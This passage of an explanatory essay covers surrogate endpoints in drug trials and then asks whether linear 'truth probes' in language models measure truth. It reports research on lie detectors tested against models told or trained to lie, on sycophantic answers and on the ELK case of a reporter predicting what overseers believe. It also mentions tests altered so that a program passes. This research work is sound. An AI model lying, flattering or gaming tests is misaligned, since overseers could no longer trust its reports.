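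An untreated patient with a reading of 5 has a fitness of 5 and a health score of 5 + 10 = 15. In a treated patient with the same reading, one point comes from the drug, so fitness is 4 and the health score is 5 + 8 = 13. Because treated patients are less fit, and therefore less healthy, than untreated patients with the same reading, the regression gives β_S = −2, as if the drug did direct harm, and the biomarker fails.

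The same problem can make a useless biomarker pass. Suppose the readings stay as before, but health equals twice the patient's fitness, plus 2 for anyone on the drug. The biomarker then has no effect on health, and the drug works by another route. At a reading of 5, the untreated patient's health is 10 and the treated patient's is 8 + 2 = 10, so β_S = 0. The biomarker satisfies Prentice's central condition for this drug, but a second drug that only raised the biomarker would not improve anyone's health.

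Randomly assigning the treatment doesn't solve this, because it removes confounding between treatment and outcome but not between surrogate and outcome (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026, *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*). Adjusting for fitness would fix the example above, but researchers can only adjust for causes they have measured.

### The proportion of the effect explained

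In 1992, statisticians proposed a percentage to replace the pass-or-fail test. If β is the treatment's total effect on the outcome, the proportion of the treatment effect explained by the surrogate is

PE = 1 − β_S/β

If a drug prevents 10 deaths per thousand patients, and adjusting for the surrogate leaves 4 of them unexplained, the surrogate explains 60% of the effect. This percentage is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict, since few surrogates could capture the whole effect.

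Despite its name, PE isn't a true proportion. In the first fitness example, β is 1 and β_S is −2, so PE is 300%. In the second, PE is 100%, although the biomarker has no effect on health. PE can also exceed 100% without any common causes. If a drug adds 1 to health through the surrogate and subtracts 0.5 through a side effect, then β is 0.5, β_S is −0.5 and PE is 200%. Without the side effect, PE would be 100%, so a high PE can be falsely reassuring.

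PE is also imprecise, because it divides by an effect that trials often measure poorly. Suppose a trial estimates β at 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.35, and β_S at 0.05. The estimated PE is 75%. Even if we knew β_S exactly, PE would range from 0% to 86% across the interval for β.

### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate is positively related to the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele traced the paradox to three sources, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* restates as questions. Might the treatment do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Might the link between the surrogate and the outcome be due to confounding? Might the treatment change the surrogate in people other than those whose health depends on it? An investigator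 who can answer "probably not" to all three has some reason for confidence, but these answers are judgements.

A harmful effect that bypasses the surrogate is the most likely explanation for most of the disasters in drug trials, including torcetrapib's. The other two sources allow a treatment to do harm through the surrogate itself.

With confounding, a surrogate can be harmful and still look beneficial. Suppose each patient's reading again equals their fitness, plus 1 if they take the drug, but health equals three times fitness minus the reading. Among untreated patients, health equals twice the reading, so those with higher readings are healthier. But the drug raises the reading by 1 and lowers health by 1.

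The third source can cause harm even when raising the surrogate would help every patient. Suppose treatment raises S by 2 in 80% of patients, for whom each unit of S adds 0.1 to health, and lowers S by 1 in the other 20%, for whom each unit adds 3.

| | 80% of patients | 20% of patients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in S | +2 | −1 | +1.4 |
| Health added by each unit of S | 0.1 | 3 | 0.68 |
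| Change in health | +0.2 | −3 | −0.44 |

The average change in S is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = +1.4. The average change in health is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.44. Someone who knew only the averages for S would multiply 1.4 by 0.68 and predict a gain of about 0.95. Multiplying the averages is safe only if the change in S and the effect of S on health are uncorrelated across patients, and here S rises in the patients who gain least from it.

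The drug in this example has no side effects, and no hidden cause distorts the relationship between S and health. Researchers who measured only S would report a clear success. If they could identify the 20% in advance, perhaps with a genetic test, they could analyse that group separately and see S fall, but otherwise they would have to measure health.

### Principal stratification

To rule out the third source, we would want to know how the treatment affects each person's reading. In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin built a definition of surrogacy on this idea. In *Informed decision‐making*, Weir and Taylor (2022) explain that each patient has two potential readings, S(0) without the treatment and S(1) with it, and two potential outcomes, T(0) and T(1). Principal stratification groups patients by the pair S(0) and S(1), then compares T(0) with T(1) within each group.

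Frangakis and Rubin set two requirements for a surrogate. The first, causal necessity, is that the treatment can affect the outcome only if it affects the surrogate. So among patients whose surrogate reading would be the same with or without the treatment, those who get it should do no better or worse than those who don't. If cholesterol is the surrogate, a drug that raised aldosterone and so harmed patients whose cholesterol it didn't change would fail this requirement. The second, statistical generalisability, is that the surrogate predicts the outcome well in a future study that measures only the surrogate.

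Nobody can observe both potential readings in one patient. A patient who takes the drug shows S(1) and T(1), but S(0) and T(0) remain unknown. Giving the drug this year and the placebo next year doesn't fully solve the problem, because the disease may have advanced by then, and a patient who died in the first year can't take part in the second.

The resulting uncertainty can be large. Suppose 70% of patients on a drug have a good reading, compared with 40% on placebo. The drug may have improved the reading in 30% of patients and worsened it in none, or improved it in 60% and worsened it in 30%. Both would give the same trial results. Margueritte and colleagues note that even infinitely many trials could not reveal how the two effects are related in individuals. A language model, by contrast, can answer the same prompt with and without steering.

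Statisticians can fill the gap with assumptions, for example that the drug never worsens anyone's reading. That assumption would rule out the 20% of patients in the worked example whom the treatment harms. In 2011, Buyse wrote that the approach was elegant but had not yet led to convincing applications, largely because of this estimation problem.

Causal necessity doesn't prevent the paradox either. That rule can fail only in a patient whose S is unchanged, and in the worked example the treatment changes S in every patient. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* notes more generally that passing the existing kinds of validation test does not rule out the paradox.

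### Validation across many trials

Prentice's criteria are meant to trace the causal chain from treatment to surrogate to outcome. The main alternative is to compare how much past treatments improved the surrogate with how much they helped patients. If the treatments that improved the surrogate more also helped patients more, we can use that pattern to predict how much a new treatment will help from its effect on the surrogate. Weir and Taylor report that researchers have widely used the first approach for vaccines and the second for cancer drugs.

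The track record involves two associations that are easy to confuse. The individual-level association describes how well the surrogate predicts the outcome across patients, after adjusting for treatment. The trial-level association describes how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome across trials. Statisticians often express each as an R², the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for.

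To find the trial-level R², researchers first estimate the treatment's effects on the surrogate (α_i) and on the true outcome (β_i) in each trial i. They then fit a line through the points (α_i, β_i). Each trial supplies only one point, even if it has 10,000 patients, so the method usually needs multiple trials, though Buyse notes that researchers can sometimes split a single large trial by country.

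An association between the biomarker and the outcome in individual patients isn't enough. Extra heartbeats were associated with death, but they still failed as a guide to treatment. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on what treatments to fund, warns against relying on patient-level association alone.

Some trials use a biomarker as an endpoint without published evidence that changing it helps patients. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) discusses trials that counted how many patients had a fall of at least 30% in parathyroid hormone, an endpoint the investigators had agreed with the FDA. The investigators acknowledged that no published data showed a clinical benefit from such a fall, but they cited observational studies in which patients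 with very high levels of the hormone had more deaths, heart problems and fractures.

Blood pressure has much better support as a surrogate. Manyara and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 123 trials of blood pressure drugs, with 613,815 participants. In those trials, larger falls in systolic pressure went with proportionally larger reductions in strokes, heart failure and deaths.

Even when a surrogate has a good track record, a small improvement in it may not be enough to predict a benefit. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which we could predict a statistically significant effect on the true outcome. Suppose that, based on past trials, we predict 2% fewer deaths for each point by which a drug lowers a biomarker, and that the prediction for a new trial could be off by 10 percentage points either way. For a drug that lowers the biomarker by 3 points,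 we would predict 6% fewer deaths, but the range would run from 4% more to 16% fewer. The drug would have to lower the biomarker by more than 5 points for the whole range to be fewer deaths.

Researchers can test such predictions on completed trials. For each trial, Bujkiewicz and colleagues hide the true outcome, predict it from the surrogate and the other trials, and check whether the real result falls inside the predicted range. A surrogate that does well has at least predicted results that were not used to fit the model.

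The threshold for a strong enough trial-level association is a convention. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care sets cut-offs, though Weir and Taylor think that context should also be considered. Many cancer surrogates would have difficulty meeting any demanding standard. In a systematic review cited by Manyara and colleagues, the correlation between treatment effects on the surrogate and on survival was 0.7 or less for 52% of surrogates, and reached 0.85 for only 23%. A correlation of 0.7 gives an R² of about 0.49, which means that the surrogate accounted for less than half of the variation between trials in the effect on survival.

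A strong association between a biomarker and an outcome in trials of existing drugs may not hold for a new kind of treatment, because the association also reflects any other effects those drugs share. Even in the meta-analysis of blood pressure drugs, drug classes differed in how much they reduced various diseases. Manyara and colleagues say that more evidence is needed before applying the result to renal denervation, a procedure that lowers blood pressure by damaging nerves around the kidneys. In cancer, the trial-level validity of progression-free survival varies with the treatment, tumour site and disease stage.

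Investigators sometimes borrow a threshold from another disease. One trial in patients with a form of heart failure set its target at 40 extra metres in a six-minute walking test. The investigators acknowledged that they had based the figure partly on trials in pulmonary arterial hypertension, because no such data existed for heart failure.

### Estimating the risk of a paradox

A regulator who sees a good result on a surrogate would like to know the chance that the drug is harming patients. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) offers a way to estimate that chance from several completed trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and one new trial that measured only the surrogate.

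One method uses completed trials to fit a curve relating the surrogate to the outcome in treated patients and another for untreated patients. Because these curves may differ in a new trial, the method estimates how much they vary between trials and generates many plausible pairs for the new one, for example 500. The share of pairs that imply a harmful treatment effect on the outcome is called the "resilience probability". Confusingly, a high value means that a paradox is likely.

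In simulations with ten completed trials, the average estimate was within 0.03 of the true probability in all six settings when the curves were flexible. In one setting, where the true probability was 0.078, fitting a straight line instead gave an average estimate of 0.838.

The method did less well on real data. Hsiao and Parast used trials comparing risperidone, a schizophrenia drug, with an older drug. The surrogate was a short symptom questionnaire and the outcome was a longer one. They treated each of 28 psychiatrists as a separate study and held out two. The estimate was 0.15 for a psychiatrist whose patients showed the paradox and 0.02 for one whose patients did not.

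They take this as a sign that the method can distinguish the two situations. But the standard errors were 0.345 and 0.308, so a gap of 0.13 could easily be due to chance. An estimate of 0.15 would also probably not have stopped anyone from using the drug. With so few patients per psychiatrist, the paradox may have been due to chance too.

The method also assumes that the new trial somewhat resembles the old ones. It allows the relationship between surrogate and outcome to vary about as much as it did in the earlier trials. A drug with an entirely new side effect could change that relationship by much more.

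### When the surrogate is an AI prediction

Medical researchers have begun to use AI models' predictions as surrogates. The FDA has approved one such tool, which assesses tissue for a form of fatty liver disease, for use in trials. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, examine when this works. They use a model trained on untreated patients to predict a patient's outcome twice, once from a measurement taken before treatment and once from a measurement taken after. The difference between the two predictions is their estimate of the treatment's effect.

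A simulation shows that accurate prediction is not enough for a biomarker to stand in for the outcome. The outcome depended equally on two hidden features of a patient, and the treatment changed only the first. The AI model received a measurement of each feature, and the researchers varied how noisy each measurement was.

| Measurement of the feature that treatment changes | Measurement of the other feature | R² for predicting outcomes | Error in the estimated treatment effect |
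|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly noisy | Exact | 0.807 | −0.217 |
| Exact | Slightly noisy | 0.807 | −0.010 |
| Exact | Very noisy | 0.515 | −0.010 |

The first two models predicted outcomes equally well, but the first missed about a third of the treatment's effect and the second missed almost none of it. The third model predicted outcomes much less well than the first but was a far better surrogate. A model's predictive accuracy depends on everything that makes patients differ, whereas a surrogate has to capture what the treatment changes. A truth probe's AUROC likewise measures prediction.

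Dean and colleagues found a similar contrast in breast cancer patients. They trained a model to predict heart failure from electrocardiograms, and it reached an average AUROC of 0.847. They then applied it to patients who had taken anthracyclines or trastuzumab, which both raise the risk of heart failure, probably by different mechanisms. The model's predictions recovered the effect of anthracyclines better than that of trastuzumab. The benchmark was a comparison with patients on other therapies, adjusted for known risk factors, so it could also be wrong.

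The remedy was to measure the real outcome in some of the treated patients. Researchers can then calculate the model's average error and correct the estimate for everyone else. In the simulation, labelling 5% of the data shrank the first model's error from −0.217 to −0.009. In the breast cancer study, a correction using real outcomes from half the patients made the estimates for both treatments consistent with the benchmark. Dean and colleagues say that without any outcomes from treated patients, researchers cannot test the assumption that the model captures the treatment's effect.

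### What trialists should report

In July 2024, an international group published two checklists for trials whose main outcome is a surrogate. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) covers the plan investigators write before a trial, and CONSORT-Surrogate covers the report they write afterwards. Nearly 200 people, including trialists, clinicians, regulators and patient representatives, rated the proposed items.

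| What trialists should state | Plan | Report |
|---|---|---|
| That the main outcome is a surrogate, and what it stands in for | Yes | Yes |
| Why they are using a surrogate | Yes | Yes |
| Which other surrogates they considered | Yes | |
| The evidence that the surrogate is valid, including for this treatment, disease and population, or the lack of such evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Whether they chose the sample size to detect an effect large enough to predict a benefit | Yes | Yes |
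| The effect on each part of a combined outcome that includes a surrogate | | Yes |
| What the result means for patients, given how valid the surrogate is | | Yes |
| Whether the trial is large and long enough to reveal harms | Yes | Yes |
| Plans to check the result against the true outcome | Yes | Yes |
| Whether and how they told participants about the surrogate | Yes | Yes |
| How others can get the data, if the trial measured both outcomes | Yes | Yes |

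Investigators can comply with the checklists by stating that no evidence supports their surrogate, because the checklists require disclosure but not validation. Even so, some items would change common practice. The group found no published trial that had told its participants about the surrogate, so it had to adapt an example. Follow-up is also uncommon. Of the cardiovascular trials with surrogate outcomes that three leading journals published between 1990 and 2011, only 27% led to a later trial that checked the finding against a true outcome.

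Manyara and colleagues also encourage investigators to record the true outcome as a secondary measure, even in a trial too small to show a benefit on it. The myeloma trial of venetoclax did this, which is how its investigators detected the extra deaths.

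## What does a truth probe measure?

A cholesterol test measures cholesterol, even if cholesterol's effect on the patient is uncertain, but a truth probe may not measure truth. Researchers fit the probe to sentences labelled true or false, so anything in the activations that correlates with those labels can give it a high AUROC. That might be truth, but it might also be the word "not", a strong association between two names, or what educated people believe.

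### The first truth probes

Language models learn by predicting the next word, and the truth of a sentence affects what comes next. A text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" will probably go on to call this an old misconception. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) uses this example to argue that activations should carry some trace of truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) later showed such a trace emerging in a one-layer toy model, trained on data in which true statements appeared alongside true ones and false alongside false. The model first memorised individual facts. Much later in training, its activations for true and false statements separated along a line, which improved its predictions.

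Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 short statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For most topics, they took facts from a table and made false statements by swapping in a value from another row, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. They trained a small neural network on a language model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about the test topic.

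The classifier's average accuracy at each model's best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Guessing would give 50%, and OPT was 54% accurate when prompted to judge the statements itself. On 245 sentences that OPT had written, the classifier's accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, though a better cutoff raised the best figure to 71%. The classifier wasn't linear, so it didn't give a single direction to steer along.

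### Contrast-consistent search

A probe trained on human labels can only learn from questions that people can answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It has four steps:

1. Take a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
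2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. This is meant to remove the effect of the words themselves.
4. Fit a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version.

The fitting procedure minimises this loss, averaged over all the questions:

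L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for both every time, so the second term, the confidence loss, falls as the smaller probability approaches zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
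| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so CCS finds a line but doesn't determine which end of it is "true". Burns and colleagues scored the probe with each end as "true" and kept the higher accuracy, so even a useless probe gets at least 50%.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Another test put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on its activations stayed above 82%. UnifiedQA may have still encoded the correct answers when it gave false ones, but it may also just perform badly on unusual prompts, since a prefix of correct answers had a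 similar effect and the wrong answers had little effect on most of the other models.

### Evidence for a single direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on much simpler sentences. Each dataset used one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and further datasets added "not", "and" or "or". When they plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variation, true and false statements formed separate clusters in the two larger models. The direction that separated true from false statements about cities often did the same for statements on other subjects.

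They also checked whether the model used this information. They asked it whether the sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true or false. Then they reran the prompt, replacing one activation at a time with the matching activation from a prompt about Toronto. Replacing the activations at the end of the sentence pushed the answer towards "true", so something stored there affects the model's answer.

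A direction that correctly separates true from false statements, both plain and negated, can't just be tracking how probable the text is. True sentences are usually more probable than false ones, and for plain city statements the correlation between truth and probability was 0.85. For negated ones it was −0.63, because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false.

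The plots also showed that the directions for plain and negated city statements were opposite in the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model. They became roughly perpendicular further up and aligned only in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggested that a second feature, which they called "close association", was involved. For example, Beijing and China are associated whether or not the sentence contains "not".

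### The trouble with "not"

Earlier probes had already mislabelled many negated statements. A few months before, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on a Llama model with about 30 billion parameters. It labelled 81% to 83% of plain science statements correctly, but only 37% to 41% of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the plain science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science statements to only 53% to 60%.

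CCS did no better. Its loss fell almost to zero, but its accuracy stayed between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the average probability of being true was 0.968 for sentences without "not" and 0.035 for sentences with it, although only about half of each kind were true. The probe was detecting negation, even though subtracting the averages should have hidden it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the subtraction removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent difference may have nothing to do with knowledge.

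Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler replied in *Truth is Universal* (2024) that the information is there, but in two dimensions. Along one, true statements score above false ones whether or not they contain "not". Along the other, which depends on the sentence's polarity, the order reverses for negated statements. With invented scores of +1 and −1:

| Statement | General truth | Polarity-dependent |
|---|---|---|
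| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | +1 |

Suppose a probe gives weight a to the first dimension and b to the second. A plain statement scores a + b if it is true and −(a + b) if it is false. Any positive a and b will separate true plain statements from false ones, so plain statements alone don't determine how to divide the weight. A negated statement scores a − b if true and b − a if false. When b is larger than a, the probe misclassifies every negated statement, which would explain accuracies below 50%.

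Training on both kinds of statement solves this by pushing b towards zero. The classifier in *Truth is Universal* reached 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies. The reply is convincing about negation, but it shows how easily a probe can succeed for the wrong reason. In the table, the polarity-dependent score is positive exactly when the sentence pairs Paris with France. A probe that relied on this score would be measuring something very like close association.

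### Layers, difficulty and instructions

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer for nine tasks. They used four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and focused on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Task | What the statement contains |
|---|---|
| F0 | One fact about a city |
| F1 | One fact with "not" |
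| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" |
| F3 | A count over two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" |
| F4 | A count over five cities |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities |
| A1, A2, A3 | An equation with one, two or three arithmetic operations |

A probe trained on F0 was nearly perfect on other F0 statements from layer 4 onwards. On the negated statements of F1, it had an AUROC of about 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, scoring almost every false statement above almost every true one. By the middle layers, it could tell true statements from false ones in both sets.

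The change reflects a shift in the relative strength of the two dimensions. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general truth direction for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had studied, each accounted for about a third. In later layers, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity-dependent one. A probe at layer 7 would look excellent to a researcher who tested it only on affirmative statements, but steering along it would favour "Paris is not in France" as well as "Paris is in France".

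Harder statements caused a different problem. The truth of counting and arithmetic statements became readable only in later layers, except for F3, which a model can solve by checking two facts without counting. At layer 25, a probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of 0.57 on F4, while one trained on F4 reached 0.82. So the activations contained information about whether the count was right, but mostly outside the direction that worked for two cities. Performance began to decline with lists of three. Similarly, an arithmetic probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

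Harder statements were also longer, so length may explain some of this. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, so it's unclear how often the models could count the cities.

Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the probe directions. For the simplest factual tasks, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones. Probes trained without the question did badly at some layers once it was added, and did consistently worse on the counting tasks. But a probe trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred poorly to the simple factual tasks without the question and almost perfectly with it, at an average AUROC of 0.96. Since one line of instructions had these effects, a long conversation might have larger ones.

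### One truth direction or many?

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the successes with the failures. They propose that a model has many truth directions, some of which work for almost any subject, some for a few and some for only one.

They tested this on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five kinds of statement: those true or false by definition, as matters of fact, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others, but they failed on two kinds of lie, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In the first, the model changed its answer to match a belief the user had stated. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie. A probe trained on the second kind had an AUROC of only 0.28 on the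 ordinary statements, because its training data labelled statements as honest when they followed the instruction, even though they were false.

Yet one probe trained on all the data did well on every kind of statement. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that probes trained on narrow data miss it. To show that specific directions also exist, they first found a general direction, which classified 85% to 100% of statements correctly, depending on the kind. They removed it from every activation, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. After removing these general directions, they still found others that worked well for one kind of statement and were close to chance on the rest.

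The team also found a good way to predict whether a probe will transfer. The usual comparison between two probe directions, the cosine of the angle between them, accounted for 56% of the variation in transfer. A version that gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more accounted for 98%. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied mostly along fewer than 100 of them, so two probes can point in very different directions and still rank statements in much the same way. The near-perpendicular directions that Poulis and colleagues found may therefore overstate how much instructions change a probe, though their transfer tests don't have this weakness.

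Ying and colleagues acknowledge that a direction that works on everything may still be just a sum of several narrower ones. They steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions and compared the probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one kind of statement raised the odds of the right answer by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Both effects are small. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction did worse because its training data mixed facts with sycophancy.

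The difficulty remains in larger models. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney then trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed, and used their written reasoning to check those beliefs. Both probes did much worse on these models. A detector that read the written reasoning remained accurate, at 82%, but Cooney had selected beliefs that appeared in that reasoning, which gave this detector an advantage. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

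### Recall and truth

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that some false answers are hard to detect because they draw on the same associations as correct ones. A model that has read a lot about Barack Obama will strongly associate him with Chicago. It may answer "Chicago" when asked where he studied, which the paper counts as correct, and give the same answer when asked where he was born, although the right answer is Honolulu. By contrast, a model that has never read about a woman called Brenda Johnston can only guess where she was born, perhaps Portland.

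To compare these two kinds of error, the team put 12,293 factual questions from Wikidata, a public database, to LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For each answer, they blocked later tokens from attending directly to the subject's name and measured how much the probabilities of the possible answers changed. If a wrong answer depended on the name more than correct answers did on average, they classed it as an associated error. They classed the other wrong answers as unassociated, meaning that the model's knowledge of the subject gave them little or no grounding. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

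They then tested how well five signals could separate each kind of error from correct answers. The AUROCs for LLaMA were:

| Signal | Associated errors | Ungrounded errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's activations | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token's activation | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

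The last row shows that a subject's popularity, measured by monthly views of its Wikipedia page, detected ungrounded errors almost as well as the best probe did. Page views contain no information about the model or its answer. A probe could therefore look very good at detecting falsehoods when it mostly detects unfamiliar subjects.

An overall AUROC would hide this. About 84% of LLaMA's errors were ungrounded, so a single probe with the best score in each column would have an AUROC of about 0.89 across all errors. People probably ask about better-known subjects than those in the database. From the least popular group of subjects to the most popular, associated errors rose from 1% to 14% of answers, while ungrounded errors fell from 94% to 34%.

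The same overlap was a problem when Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse questions. After training on questions that had produced ungrounded errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It also refused 28% of questions that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it didn't distinguish between these two groups. When they instead trained it on questions that had produced associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

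They conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, and only secondarily whether the answer is true. Their way of sorting errors somewhat favours this conclusion, because it counts errors as associated if they depend on the subject's name in the way correct answers do. But associated errors also resembled correct answers in parts of the model that the sorting didn't use. An AUROC of 0.69 is better than guessing, so some information about truth may remain. The last-token probe read only the final layer, and a probe in a middle layer might find more.

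If a truth direction mostly tracks recall, steering along it might make the model's activations for Brenda Johnston look more like those for Obama, but steering couldn't supply her birthplace.

### Mistakes in the labels

People who write labels are also prone to errors of association. In the Obama example, Cheang and colleagues count a false answer as correct. Obama taught law in Chicago but studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

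Azaria and Mitchell had two people check the science facts that ChatGPT wrote, and removed 48 that at least one of them questioned. Among the remaining facts, Levinstein and Herrmann still found the claim that humans have five senses, which is debatable at best. Three people judged the sentences that OPT wrote, and all three marked as false the claim that Lima averages an hour of sunshine a day, although it is true in winter.

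Random labeling errors do little harm to a mean difference, because they shorten the vector without changing its direction. If a share e of the labels in each class is wrong, and the errors are unrelated to content, the mean difference Δμ becomes (1 − 2e)Δμ.

Systematic mistakes turn it. Suppose activations have two numbers, the first +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, the second +1 for statements that most people believe and −1 for those they don't. A familiar truth is (1, 1), an obvious falsehood is (−1, −1), a popular misconception is (−1, 1) and a little-known truth is (1, −1). The training data contains familiar truths, obvious falsehoods and perhaps a few misconceptions:

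| Misconceptions in the training data | Mean difference | Score of a misconception | Score of a little-known truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| 10% of the "false" class, correctly labelled | (2, 1.8) | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 10% of the "true" class, wrongly labelled | (1.8, 2) | +0.2 | −0.2 |

In the last row, the labellers share the misconceptions, and the probe ranks a popular error above an obscure truth. Logistic regression, if fitted for long enough, would put all its weight on belief, because belief, unlike truth, now separates the two classes perfectly. Steering along that vector would push the model towards whatever most people think.

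Label errors are probably rare in datasets about which country a city is in. They are likely more common in datasets on medicine, history or economics, where a tool for reducing false answers would be more useful.

### Truth and informed belief

The first row of the table has no labelling errors, but the direction weights belief and truth equally. When every statement in the data is either true and believed or false and disbelieved, we can't tell from the labels whether a probe has found truth or belief. Levinstein and Herrmann list several properties that would have fitted their data as well as truth did, including "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community". The belief could also be one person's, such as the user's.

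This problem is central to the Alignment Research Center's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. The report imagines an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, which people watch through a camera. Using their own answers as labels, they train a second system, a reporter, to read the first one's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter could learn to report what the internal state contains, or it could learn to predict what a well-informed person watching the camera would believe. Both kinds of reporter fit the labels perfectly as long as the camera shows what is in the vault. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, only the second kind still fits them, because the people giving the labels also believe the diamond is there.

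Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe without human answers, partly to avoid finding what people believe instead of what is true. It trains the probe to be consistent under negation, but informed belief has this property too, since someone who accepts a statement will usually reject its opposite. A probe for what experts believe would therefore have a very low loss. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that coherence alone can't isolate truth.

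For everyday questions, the difference hardly matters. Informed people are right about which country Bishkek is in, and a model steered towards their beliefs would give better answers than one that guesses or flatters. The two come apart in three main situations:

- **Experts are wrong.** Steering towards informed belief would then suppress a correct answer if the model had one.
- **The evidence misleads people.** The vault is an example, and so is a program that passes its tests because someone altered the tests.
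- **People can't check the answer.** The model may have worked out something that no labeller could confirm.

Researchers can rule out some of the alternatives, but not all, by adding misconceptions and little-known truths to the data with carefully checked labels, as in the second row of the table. Some alternatives remain because researchers can only label a statement once some informed person knows the answer. A stricter test would use questions that experts got wrong at first and that a later experiment or proof settled. Researchers would train the probe on labels from before the discovery, then check whether its output on these questions matched the experts' original answer or the later result. Few questions would qualify, because the model must have learned or worked out the right answer without that answer already being common knowledge in its training text.

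## Does a truth direction keep its meaning during a conversation?

Most of the probes described so far read a single statement, sometimes preceded by a line of instructions. But people usually send a chatbot several messages in a row, so a fixed steering vector has to mean the same thing at the tenth message as at the first. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found that a truth direction could rank true answers above false ones at the start of a conversation and below them at the end.

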